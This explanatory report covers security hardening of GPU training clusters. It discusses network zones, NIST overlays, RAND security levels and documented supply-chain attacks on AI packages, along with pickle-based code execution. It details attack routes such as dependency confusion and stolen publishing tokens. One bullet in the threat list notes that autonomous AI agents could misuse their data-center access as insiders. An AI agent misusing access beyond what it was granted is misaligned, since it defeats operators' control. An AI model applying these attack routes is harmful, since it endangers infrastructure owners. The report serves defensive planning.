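# Security hardening and network segmentation for machine learning infrastructure and GPU clusters

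## The parts of a GPU cluster and what attackers want from them

Machine learning infrastructure is the hardware and software that organizations use to train and run AI models. For large models, its core is a GPU cluster, a group of servers joined by networks fast enough for them to work on one problem together. Each server has several graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The methods for protecting these systems long predate AI. Hardening means removing or locking down whatever a system does not need and patching the rest. Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and allowing only approved traffic between them. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for their work.

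Clusters vary greatly in size. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan and notes that many operators worldwide run hundreds of GPUs rather than tens of thousands. The cluster in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) is more than a hundred times larger and spans several buildings.

### One training job, step by step

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster management software company Lablup, documents a training job in unusual detail. The developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, on 63 servers with eight GPUs each. Most of the parameters are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

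The job begins when a researcher connects to a login server (through a virtual private network on the Japanese cluster) and assembles the training program from the team's own code, open-source packages and a container image, which bundles an application with the software it depends on. Much of this software comes from outside the organization. The Solar Open run, for example, used a base image from NVIDIA and a development build of PyTorch, the open-source machine learning library. The training pipeline is the whole chain of code, packages, data and jobs that turns raw data into a trained model.

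*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes object storage as the usual place to keep raw data such as video, audio and documents. Object storage has no folders and offers two basic operations, storing an object and fetching it. After preprocessing, the data goes to the GPU servers. At the start of a session on Lablup's cluster, each server loaded about 200 gigabytes into its own memory over about 25 minutes. After that, the servers rarely used the shared storage except to save their progress.

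A scheduler decides which servers run the job and starts the containers on them. Slurm is common on research-style clusters, and Kubernetes, which came out of cloud computing, is becoming more common. Lablup's scheduler allocates either all sixty servers the job needs or none, because a job with one server missing would hang while starting up.

Each GPU then processes its share of the data and computes gradients, which are corrections to the weights. The GPUs pool their gradients so they all apply the same update, and the cycle repeats. Solar Open's configuration kept six copies of the model in GPU memory, each spread over ten servers. All six copies advanced at the pace of the slowest server.

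Hardware fails often enough that a training run must regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which it can resume. During the main phase of training, Lablup's cluster wrote a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, with roughly 20 gigabytes from each server and around 1.2 terabytes in total. Over 55 days, Lablup counted 523 checkpoint events, and storage use grew by about 510 terabytes, mostly from checkpoint files. Konishi and colleagues sized their storage for multi-terabyte checkpoints every hour. A defender therefore has to protect many partly trained versions of the model well before training finishes.

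When training ends, the final weights go to inference servers, which answer users' requests. In Guo and Tomlinson's design, an AI gateway in front of these servers routes requests, limits their rate and filters their content.

### The networks and who can reach them

The job touches five networks:

| Network | What it carries | Who or what normally reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end | Logins, downloads, data transfers, requests to finished models | Users and outside systems, after authentication |
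| Storage | Training data and checkpoints | Servers that mount the file systems; users only through login or transfer servers |
| Management | Remote control, configuration, monitoring | Administrators |
| Back-end fabric | Gradients and other traffic between GPUs in different servers | Servers assigned to a job, and the code running on them |
| NVLink | Traffic between GPUs within a server or rack | Code running on those GPUs |

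Builders group these in different ways. Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters as a cloud service, counts three networks and reaches storage over the front-end network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for the company's own systems, describes separate compute and storage fabrics and two management networks. The in-band management network depends on the server's operating system, and the out-of-band one does not. Both run over the same physical Ethernet and are separated by virtual networks. Lablup's cluster uses physically separate networks for compute, storage and management. Lablup and Konishi's team both give performance as the reason for separating traffic, since they don't want a burst of checkpoint traffic to delay the gradients. Security teams therefore inherit boundaries that engineers chose for performance.

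The out-of-band network connects to the most sensitive controls in the building, the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small separate computer on a server's board that lets someone control the server remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. An administrator or intruder with access to it can restart the machine, replace its firmware or change how it boots.

The back-end fabric gets much of its speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. Nobody needs to log in over this fabric, but every user's code sends traffic across it. This matters most when a cluster has several tenants, meaning customers or teams that should not see one another's data. Oracle gives its tenants whole servers with full administrator rights, and designs the fabric assuming that some of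 them will attack it.

How long defenders have to notice a theft depends heavily on which network the thief can use, because the networks' speeds differ enormously. On Lablup's cluster, NVLink carries 1,800 gigabytes per second, the links from one server to the back-end fabric carry 400, and the server's storage link carries 25. The management port on the Japanese servers carries about an eighth of a gigabyte per second. At full speed, a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint would cross that storage link in under a minute, but would take more than two and a half hours through the management port.

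### Four zones

NIST sorts the same equipment by function. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divided scientific supercomputers into four zones, each with one function and one security policy. Guo and Tomlinson applied the same division to AI data centers.

- The access zone holds the login servers, the data transfer servers and the AI gateway. It is the part that faces the outside world.
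- The management zone holds the scheduler, the configuration databases and the monitoring systems.
- The computing zone holds the GPU servers.
- The data storage zone holds the file systems, object stores and databases. These include vector databases, which store embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image) and return the entries most similar to a query.

Users enter through the access zone, submit work to the scheduler with commands, and see only the files their permissions allow. Administrators reach the management zone through an extra barrier, such as a separate private network or a bastion host (a dedicated gateway server). The networks cross zone boundaries, and the management network connects to every zone.

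A breach in one zone can easily spread to the next. Most cluster file systems rely on the mounting machine's operating system to enforce permissions, so a rogue machine that mounts one controls all its data. Guo and colleagues also warn that, depending on the configuration, administrator rights on one compute server may give someone administrator rights on every system in the cluster.

### What there is to steal or break

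Model weights are the main target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they contain the results of the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief does not have to pay. Running a stolen model takes only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy, or get it back. RAND identified at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

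The code on the same machines is also valuable to attackers because it can reveal techniques that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats these techniques as a separate target. They are harder to contain than weights, since a short written description or a conversation can be enough to pass one on.

An intruder can copy training data or alter it. Copying exposes any personal records, patient files or trade secrets in the data. Alteration, known as poisoning, makes the model trained on the data unreliable, and the owner may discover this only after paying for the training.

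An attacker can sabotage a training run without access to any data. Because every server waits for every other, stopping one stops the job. On Lablup's cluster, a crash just before a save would have discarded about 2.2 hours of work on 480 GPUs, or over 1,000 GPU-hours. Loading the checkpoint to restart took a median of 31 minutes. A subtler attacker would slow one server down. Lablup's operators already struggled with accidental slowdowns, which may produce no error code, and found slow servers only by comparing speeds across sessions. Deliberate interference could be mistaken for an ordinary fault for some time.

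Some intruders want only the computing time. Guo and colleagues list abuse of computing resources as a threat to both login servers and compute servers. The owner loses expensive, scarce capacity. Such theft is probably easiest to hide on a cluster with many small users. If one job keeps the GPUs more than 99 percent busy, as Solar Open's did, a second workload would soon slow that job down.

Finally, denial of service makes a system unavailable to its users. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who flood an inference service with inputs that need unusually heavy computation, and others who cut off the data stream to a model that trains continuously. Shared storage can be overloaded even without an attacker. When Upstage first scaled its training to sixty servers, the servers' combined small reads overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. Start-up took more than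 eight hours until engineers from several companies cut it to under eight minutes. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

### How a cluster differs from an office network

Most traffic in a training cluster runs between servers and never crosses the boundary with the internet, whereas much of the traffic that worries an office's security team does. A firewall at that boundary can inspect the cluster's logins and downloads, but not the gradients its servers exchange during training.

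The second difference, intolerance of delay, makes it hard to put inspection inside the cluster. A pause that an email user would not notice holds up every GPU in the job. Guo and colleagues observe that users of these systems may value security only as long as it does not significantly slow them down, and that data transfer servers often do without an ordinary pass-through firewall for this reason. RDMA makes inspection harder still because its traffic bypasses the operating system and, with it, the operating system's protections. Scanning the storage is also hard, since most malware scanners are suited to a single machine and a cluster may hold petabytes.

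Office staff mostly run finished products that an IT department has approved, but researchers write their own programs, recompile them often and install open-source packages with long chains of dependencies. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. A research cluster exists to run new and unreviewed code, so strict lists of approved software, a standard form of hardening, work far better on a payroll server.

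The hardware also passes from one user to another. A job may leave data in memory or on the GPU, and the next job may be able to read it unless the operator clears it. One cluster may also hold projects with different levels of sensitivity, which need a wider range of rules. Guo and Tomlinson point to a three-way conflict in rented data centers, where users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator has to guard against both groups' code.

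### The scale of attackers and the five security levels

How much protection a cluster needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale in full. The resources in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People, time and budget |
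|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but existing access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
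| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. Least privilege is one of the basic measures at SL1. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks to an organization at SL2. RAND limited the scale to the theft of weights and left out data poisoning and system availability, so a high level does not assure that a training run is safe from sabotage.

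A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 RAND required only that this claim be plausible, and in 2024 it judged that no organization could yet reach that level. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on the strongest attackers ranged from believing that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

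## What official security guidance asks for, and where it fits AI clusters badly

RAND's scale helps an operator decide which attackers to prepare for, but the operator also needs a list of security measures to put in place. In the United States that list often starts with Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security requirements for all kinds of computer systems. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, and private companies may use it voluntarily. In recent years NIST has been adapting it, first to supercomputers and now to AI.

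### Controls, baselines and overlays

SP 800-53 is a catalog of security requirements called controls. Each control has a code that starts with letters for its family, such as AC for access control or SC for system and communications protection. SC-8, for example, requires an organization to protect information while it travels over a network. Some controls have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement and are numbered in parentheses. SC-8(1) requires the organization to provide that protection with cryptography, which usually means encrypting the traffic.

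No system needs the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes three baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. The moderate baseline, for serious harm, has 287 controls (counting enhancements), including SC-8 and SC-8(1).

An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding controls or changing how existing ones apply. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) does this for supercomputers. It leaves SC-8(1) unchanged for connections with the outside world. Inside the machine, it says encryption "may not be practical at this time" and allows a compensating control, meaning a different measure that serves the same purpose. One example is a private network that outside machines cannot send traffic to. An auditor who checked a cluster against the plain baseline would probably mark its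 unencrypted internal traffic as a failure, but the same cluster could pass under the overlay if its operator had isolated that traffic properly.

### From supercomputers to AI data centers

The overlay grew out of a problem that Guo (2024) described in a presentation to supercomputer users. Institutions worked separately and considered some security information too sensitive to publish. Their machines were also so complex and varied that solutions were hard to share. SP 800-223, in which Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues set out the four zones, gave these institutions a common vocabulary and a shared analysis of threats.

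The overlay, SP 800-234, then set requirements for the zones. For example, only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones, and users may access only the compute servers that the scheduler has assigned them. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* took comments on the draft for three months in 2025, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. Both versions tailor 60 controls. The draft explains most of the changes to these controls, though the final wording may differ in places.

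The draft overlay treats most ordinary security practice as applicable to supercomputers. It tailors 60 of its 288 controls, about a fifth, and applies the other 228 exactly as they would apply to an office network. The unchanged controls include all those on incident response, supply chains and personnel, as well as SC-7, on boundary protection, the control closest to network segmentation.

The overlay rests on the experience of its 17 authors, who came from NIST, the Defense Department, NASA, national laboratories, universities and a state supercomputer center. In the University of Arkansas' *Czarnezki Helps Develop Security Guidance for High-Performance Computing Systems*, one of them, Ian Czarnezki, described the group as "subject matter experts." Their agreement is good evidence of what administrators of large machines find workable, but not that the controls stop attacks, since they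 report no tests of that. None of them worked for a company that trains frontier models, so the overlay reflects the needs of scientific computing more than those of commercial AI.

### Where performance changed the requirement

Encryption is the clearest case of a requirement being relaxed for the sake of speed. The authors judged it not yet feasible on 2025 hardware, but they did not measure how much it would slow a machine down. They expect it may become feasible as hardware improves.

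The logging requirements were also relaxed, because a parallel job can produce the same log entry on every server it uses, and the volume can slow the system or overflow the log storage. Under AU-2, the control on event logging, operators may remove duplicates and record fewer kinds of events if they can tolerate the risk. Guo, Licata and colleagues recommend the most detailed logs for the management zone, followed in order by the access, data storage and computing zones. They warn against cutting back on records of what administrators do.

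This order suits a supercomputer, where an intruder in the management zone could take over everything else. But on a training cluster, it leaves the least detailed logs in the two zones that hold the weights. Someone whose job gives them access to a checkpoint could copy it without entering the management zone.

The guidance adapts two controls, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning and SI-3 on malicious code, to what is practical on a cluster. If a thousand servers run the same system image, scanning one of them (or the image itself) may be enough. A full scan of shared storage is often impossible, and a scan launched from every server would read the same files over and over. The guidance favors checking programs as they run. It also relies on users' own computers, where organizational policy already requires malware protection, to catch infected files before upload. Scanning on users' computers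 does little against a malicious package that the cluster downloads directly from the internet.

Long jobs make it difficult to patch on schedule. SI-2 requires an organization to fix flaws within a period it sets for itself, and a job in the computing zone may outlast that period. Guo, Licata and colleagues write that such jobs need "special handling" but don't say what kind. Lablup's records of the Solar Open training cover 55 days, long enough to run past a monthly patch deadline. One option is for the operator to stop the job just after saving a checkpoint, patch the servers and resume. Judging by Lablup's median of 31 minutes to load a checkpoint, the reload alone would take about 250 GPU-hours on a 480-GPU job, not counting the time spent patching.

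Only one of the 60 controls, SC-4, deals specifically with GPUs and similar chips. Under it, operators should clear a user's data from a chip before assigning the chip to the next user. According to the guidance, a machine with several tenants may need its own overlay. The guidance therefore leaves out much of the commercial market, where companies rent GPUs in clusters shared with other customers.

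The guidance fits AI clusters worst when it comes to checkpoints, the intermediate results of training. Guo, Licata and colleagues reason that a full backup may cost too much, partly because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value." This is reasonable for a weather simulation, which its operators can run again, but a late checkpoint is almost the finished model. The remark is about which data to back up, not which data to secure, but an operator who took it as a general guide to value would protect the wrong things.

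### What the July 2026 draft finds different

In the draft NIST SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers directly with supercomputers. The US government's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST's information technology laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced the draft jointly. It covers only the computing environment. A separate initiative covers the building, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chain, although the draft lists insiders and suppliers among the threats.

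The access zone changes most. On a supercomputer it serves a known group of researchers, whereas an AI data center may answer requests from the general public through its gateway. The data center may also pull in outside data while a model is answering, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. These documents are often stored on a company's ordinary office systems or in a public cloud, so the security of the model's answers depends partly on machines outside the data center.

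The other zones differ more in degree than in kind. The computing zone has more accelerators per server, from several makers, each with its own drivers and libraries to patch. The storage zone relies more on object storage and adds services such as vector databases. The management zone needs more monitoring, usually run by a dedicated security team, because more people use the system and more regulations apply to its data. Some of the listed differences, such as the use of less precise arithmetic, come with no security consequence.

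Guo and Tomlinson then go through 14 threats and challenges. Several overlap with those on any large system, including denial of service, attacks through suppliers and tampering with firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls hardware). Others are specific to AI or more serious there:

- An attacker can copy a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Each question may look legitimate, so a firewall that admits ordinary customers will admit the attacker as well.
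- AI agents that act on their own inside the data center can become "insiders," with access that an attacker might exploit or that the agents might misuse.
- Training across several data centers sends internal traffic over long-distance links, where an attacker could intercept it.
- Faulty chips can return wrong results without any error message. This silent data corruption needs no attacker, but it can spoil a model much as sabotage would.

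Long-distance training also undermines one of the overlay's main concessions. Guo, Licata and colleagues accepted unencrypted internal traffic because they assumed it stayed on a private network inside the machine. Once gradients travel between sites, the operator can no longer rely on that isolation in the same way, so the case for encrypting those links is much stronger than for traffic between neighboring servers.

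The draft's recommendations fall under six headings. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to strengthen the access zone, above all by recording queries and answers to spot distillation. They also advise monitoring who uses data and models and how programs communicate across the cluster. They recommend zero trust, which checks every request even when it comes from inside the network, though experts disagree about how far it can extend into a GPU fabric. They pair it with two hardware protections: a root of trust, which checks software before it runs, and confidential computing, which shields data in use from the data center's own operators.

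The remaining headings concern process. A person should approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service, so that nobody deploys the wrong one by accident. Training jobs should survive the loss of a server, for example by recomputing only the lost part of a step. Designers should build in security and the means of verifying it from the start.

These general principles are sound, but none is a control that an auditor could check. Guo and Tomlinson don't say which entries in SP 800-53 should change for an AI data center, or how. They describe the dangers of management controllers and links between sites at some length, but make no specific recommendation for either.

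The draft also conflicts with the overlay. Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logs at every point where the system touches data, without slowing the computation, but Guo, Licata and colleagues let operators cut logging because it slows the computation. The overlay also lets users move between servers without repeating the multi-factor authentication they passed at the entrance, and it reports that operators often let logins last indefinitely, whereas zero trust would require continuous checks. NIST will need to settle these conflicts before it can turn the draft into controls.

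*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Guo and Tomlinson's draft as implementing the AI Action Plan's call for standards. Guo and Tomlinson present it more modestly, as a foundation for later guidelines, and state that established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centers are lacking. The draft's comment period closed on September 25, 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

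### Six gaps in existing standards

An independent review had reached a similar conclusion five months before the draft. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used standards with how training clusters work. The standards include SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 auditing scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. For each, the Foundation looked for assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility that fail in these clusters. To keep the problem manageable, it considered only single-owner, single-tenant data centers that train frontier models.

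The Foundation found that nobody had designed these standards for AI training, although many of their controls remain useful. It identified six gaps:

1. Most standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center. The segmentation and inspection they call for are less useful for traffic between a cluster's own servers.
2. The management systems, including BMCs and the software that controls the fabric, can spread one compromise across the whole cluster.
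3. Accelerators, network cards and switches all contain firmware that the owner has to trust. Because few companies make this equipment, buyers have little power to demand better security.
4. Existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or who may access them.
5. Monitoring tools from office networks may not keep up with the traffic. Once defenders do find an intruder, they have to weigh containment against the cost of idle GPUs.
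6. Strong state attackers may use physical access or the signals that equipment gives off, but data center standards rarely address such signals outside classified facilities.

The boldest claim is that inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics." On an office network, traffic between two segments passes through a firewall that can read and block it, but the back-end fabric has no such firewall, and its traffic moves too fast for ordinary security equipment to examine.

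NIST's overlay supports the part about inspection. Guo, Licata and colleagues suggest copying data that comes in from outside and inspecting the copy, so that the original can continue at full speed. Within the computing zone, however, they class connections between the servers of one job as authorized, which in practice means trusting them.

The part about enforcement seems too strong. Oracle designs its fabric on the assumption that some tenants will attack it, which suggests that an operator can limit which servers exchange traffic even if nothing inspects the contents. Such limits help less in a single-tenant cluster, the case the Foundation chose, because an intruder inside the one big job would already be on a server that is allowed to communicate with the others.

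The checkpoint gap also looks narrower on a close reading of SP 800-53. The moderate baseline includes SC-28(1), which requires cryptographic protection for stored information, and the overlay leaves it unchanged. But the organization has to specify which information the control covers, and nothing in the catalogue prompts it to name checkpoints. An experienced operator could close this gap without waiting for a new standard, but an inexperienced one might not notice it. Comparing documents can show that a standard omits a subject, but not how often attackers exploit the omission or whether clusters that follow the standard suffer fewer breaches.

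Like NIST, the Foundation recommends overlays as the remedy, but it would start from the high baseline rather than the moderate one. NIST chose the moderate baseline so that the overlay would suit a wide range of supercomputers, whereas the Foundation was thinking of attacks by the most capable states. An operator aiming for RAND's SL4 or SL5 would have reason to choose the high baseline, though neither baseline was designed mainly to prevent the theft of model weights.

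The Foundation also wants operators to plan for AI-specific incidents, an area where NIST's work confirms that a gap remains. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. (SI stands for "super intelligence," which NIST now uses in place of "AI.") In November, NIST still listed an update of its incident response guidelines as future work.

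The table restates the main changes in AI terms. The first seven rows draw on NIST's draft supercomputer overlay and the last three on the Foundation's recommendations.

| General practice | AI asset | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt network traffic | Gradients on the back-end fabric | Isolate the network where encryption is too slow |
| Log security events | GPU servers sharing one job | Drop duplicates and log the management zone most closely |
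| Scan for malware | Training data in shared storage | Scan files before upload and programs as they run |
| Scan for vulnerabilities | Identical GPU servers | Scan one server or the shared system image |
| Patch by a deadline | Servers in a long training run | Plan patches around the job |
| Allow only approved software | Researchers' training code | Run it without special privileges and keep projects apart |
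| Clear shared memory | GPU memory | Erase one user's data before the next user starts |
| Restrict sensitive storage | Checkpoints | Treat the storage as a high-privilege system |
| Restrict administrator access | BMCs and fabric controls | Isolate them and guard them most strictly |
| Prepare for incidents | Weights and training runs | Plan for theft, altered checkpoints and sabotage |

### NIST's other AI projects

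NIST has two other projects that, judging by their names, might fill these gaps. The first, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), applies SP 800-53 to AI. NIST began it with a concept paper in August 2025, after participants in an earlier workshop asked for practical guidelines (NIST, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). Waters (2025), in *NIST's New AI Security Controls*, lists five planned subjects: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and secure software development for AI.

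None of the five is about clusters or data centers. They deal mostly with how an organization uses or builds an AI system, and would leave the machines it runs on to documents like SP 800-234. Progress has been gradual. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), listed no finished overlay after its update that month.

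The second project, the Cyber AI Profile, is more general. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the results an organization should achieve, such as detecting attacks, and leaves the choice of controls to the organization. The National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026. Such a profile can help managers set priorities, but an engineer deciding how to separate a storage network from a management network would need more specific guidance.

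The planned overlay on software development affects a training cluster more directly than the others, because the code and packages that developers choose run on every server in a job. NIST (2025) has proposed linking the controls in SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, its guidance on secure software development for AI models, which would let developers meet the newer guidance through security practices their organizations already follow.

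## Compromised packages and model files: evidence on securing the training pipeline

The outside packages in a training job run with the researcher's permissions, so malware in one can access whatever the researcher can. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with such software before the victim installs it. Much of what defenders know about these attacks comes from incident reports, which the maintainers of hijacked projects often publish with detailed timelines. The best-known AI cases involve the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which pip, Python's standard installer, downloads packages by default.

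### Four attacks on AI packages

In December 2022, an attacker got malware into PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions released every day, without breaking into any account. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip preferred the PyPI version. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. PyTorch reported that the package collected environment variables, SSH keys (which open remote logins) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not take model weights.

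The package reached people who installed a Linux nightly build through pip between December 25 and 30, but the malware ran only if their code imported the package. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. The attack would have failed if the PyTorch team had already registered the package's name on PyPI. The team registered a replacement name there afterward. Stable releases of PyTorch were safe, but large training jobs such as Solar Open's don't always use them.

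In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a widely used image recognition package, through the project's build system. The maintainers published new versions with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build scripts. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker targeted the build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. A reviewer who read only the project's source code could have missed the tampering. The attacker later published two more versions using an old, unrevoked PyPI token.

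Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions of the Ultralytics package installed a cryptocurrency miner. The victims therefore lost computing time. The first version stayed online for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Another malicious version appeared through the same build system three and a half hours after the first was removed. Building the releases from scratch, without the shared cache, would have blocked the first two versions, and revoking the old token would have blocked the others.

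LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026, in the year's best-documented case involving an AI package. It is a gateway that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface, so it often holds its users' keys to those services. It is more common in applications than in training jobs, but it can be installed unnoticed as a dependency of another package.

In March, attackers hijacked Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes of the resulting LiteLLM compromise: LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, every release step shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials. The hijacked scanner read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The malware searched for SSH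 keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

LiteLLM said the March versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes even if everyone had fetched the newest version. Pinning Trivy to a fixed version, or running the scan without access to publishing credentials, would probably have stopped the attack.

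LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and signed container images, and moved to short-lived publishing credentials. An attacker still got through in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct the sequence:

1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team soon removed the file but did not revoke the key.
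2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. The token gave full control of all LiteLLM's repositories.
3. The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens and then tried to change the release process, but could not get the change approved. The owner's token allowed the attacker to switch off the restrictions.
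4. On October 21, the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. Revoking the exposed key in May would have closed this route, and a token limited to proposing changes would have given the attacker far less access.

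The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 package was available on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and the container images for almost an hour longer. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe malware that ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that it took cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, and the model providers' keys in the gateway's database. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing which AI models they could access with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

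Other attackers have since used similar methods. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that in November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework in about half an hour. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, this malware also ran every time Python started and looked for secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub Actions.

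### How common such attacks are

These reports prove that certain attack routes work. An operator can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is, because unnoticed attacks go unreported and a company that loses credentials may not announce it. The reports also cover popular packages that many people watch. Private packages used by only one company could have the same weaknesses without anyone outside learning of it.

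Download counts are a poor measure of harm. Automated systems often download the same package many times, which inflates the count, but a single download into a shared container image can reach every server in a cluster. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the March attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK describes this as exposure, not proof that any of them was breached. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from that month's release either.

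None of the four attacks is known to have led to stolen model weights or a sabotaged training run. The attackers mostly stole credentials, and nobody outside the victims knows how many of those gave access to stored checkpoints. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for protecting credentials than for any estimate of the risk to weights.

Attackers also use stolen credentials to compromise other projects, so a careful project can suffer because of a careless one several steps away. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the March compromise of LiteLLM to a campaign that began five days earlier with the security scanner Trivy, moved through JavaScript packages and another scanner, and reached the telnyx package three days after LiteLLM.

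### Why loading a model file can run code

A model file can carry malware, just as a package can. For years, people usually saved PyTorch models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions make the loader look up functions by name and call them. Python needs those calls to rebuild complicated objects, but the file's author chooses the functions, so a malicious file can call one that runs system commands. The code runs during loading, so inspecting the model afterward can't prevent the attack.

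Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers. The file starts with a description of each array (its name, type, shape and position), followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. However, training checkpoints also record things like the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator, and training code often still uses pickle for these.

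Restricted loading keeps pickle but allows only a short list of functions and object types. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later, its developers disclosed that in earlier versions a malicious file could run code despite the restriction, so teams that had turned it on but not updated PyTorch were still vulnerable. Restricted loading also blocks some legitimate files, which may lead users to turn it off. In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restricted loading rejected 15 percent of those.

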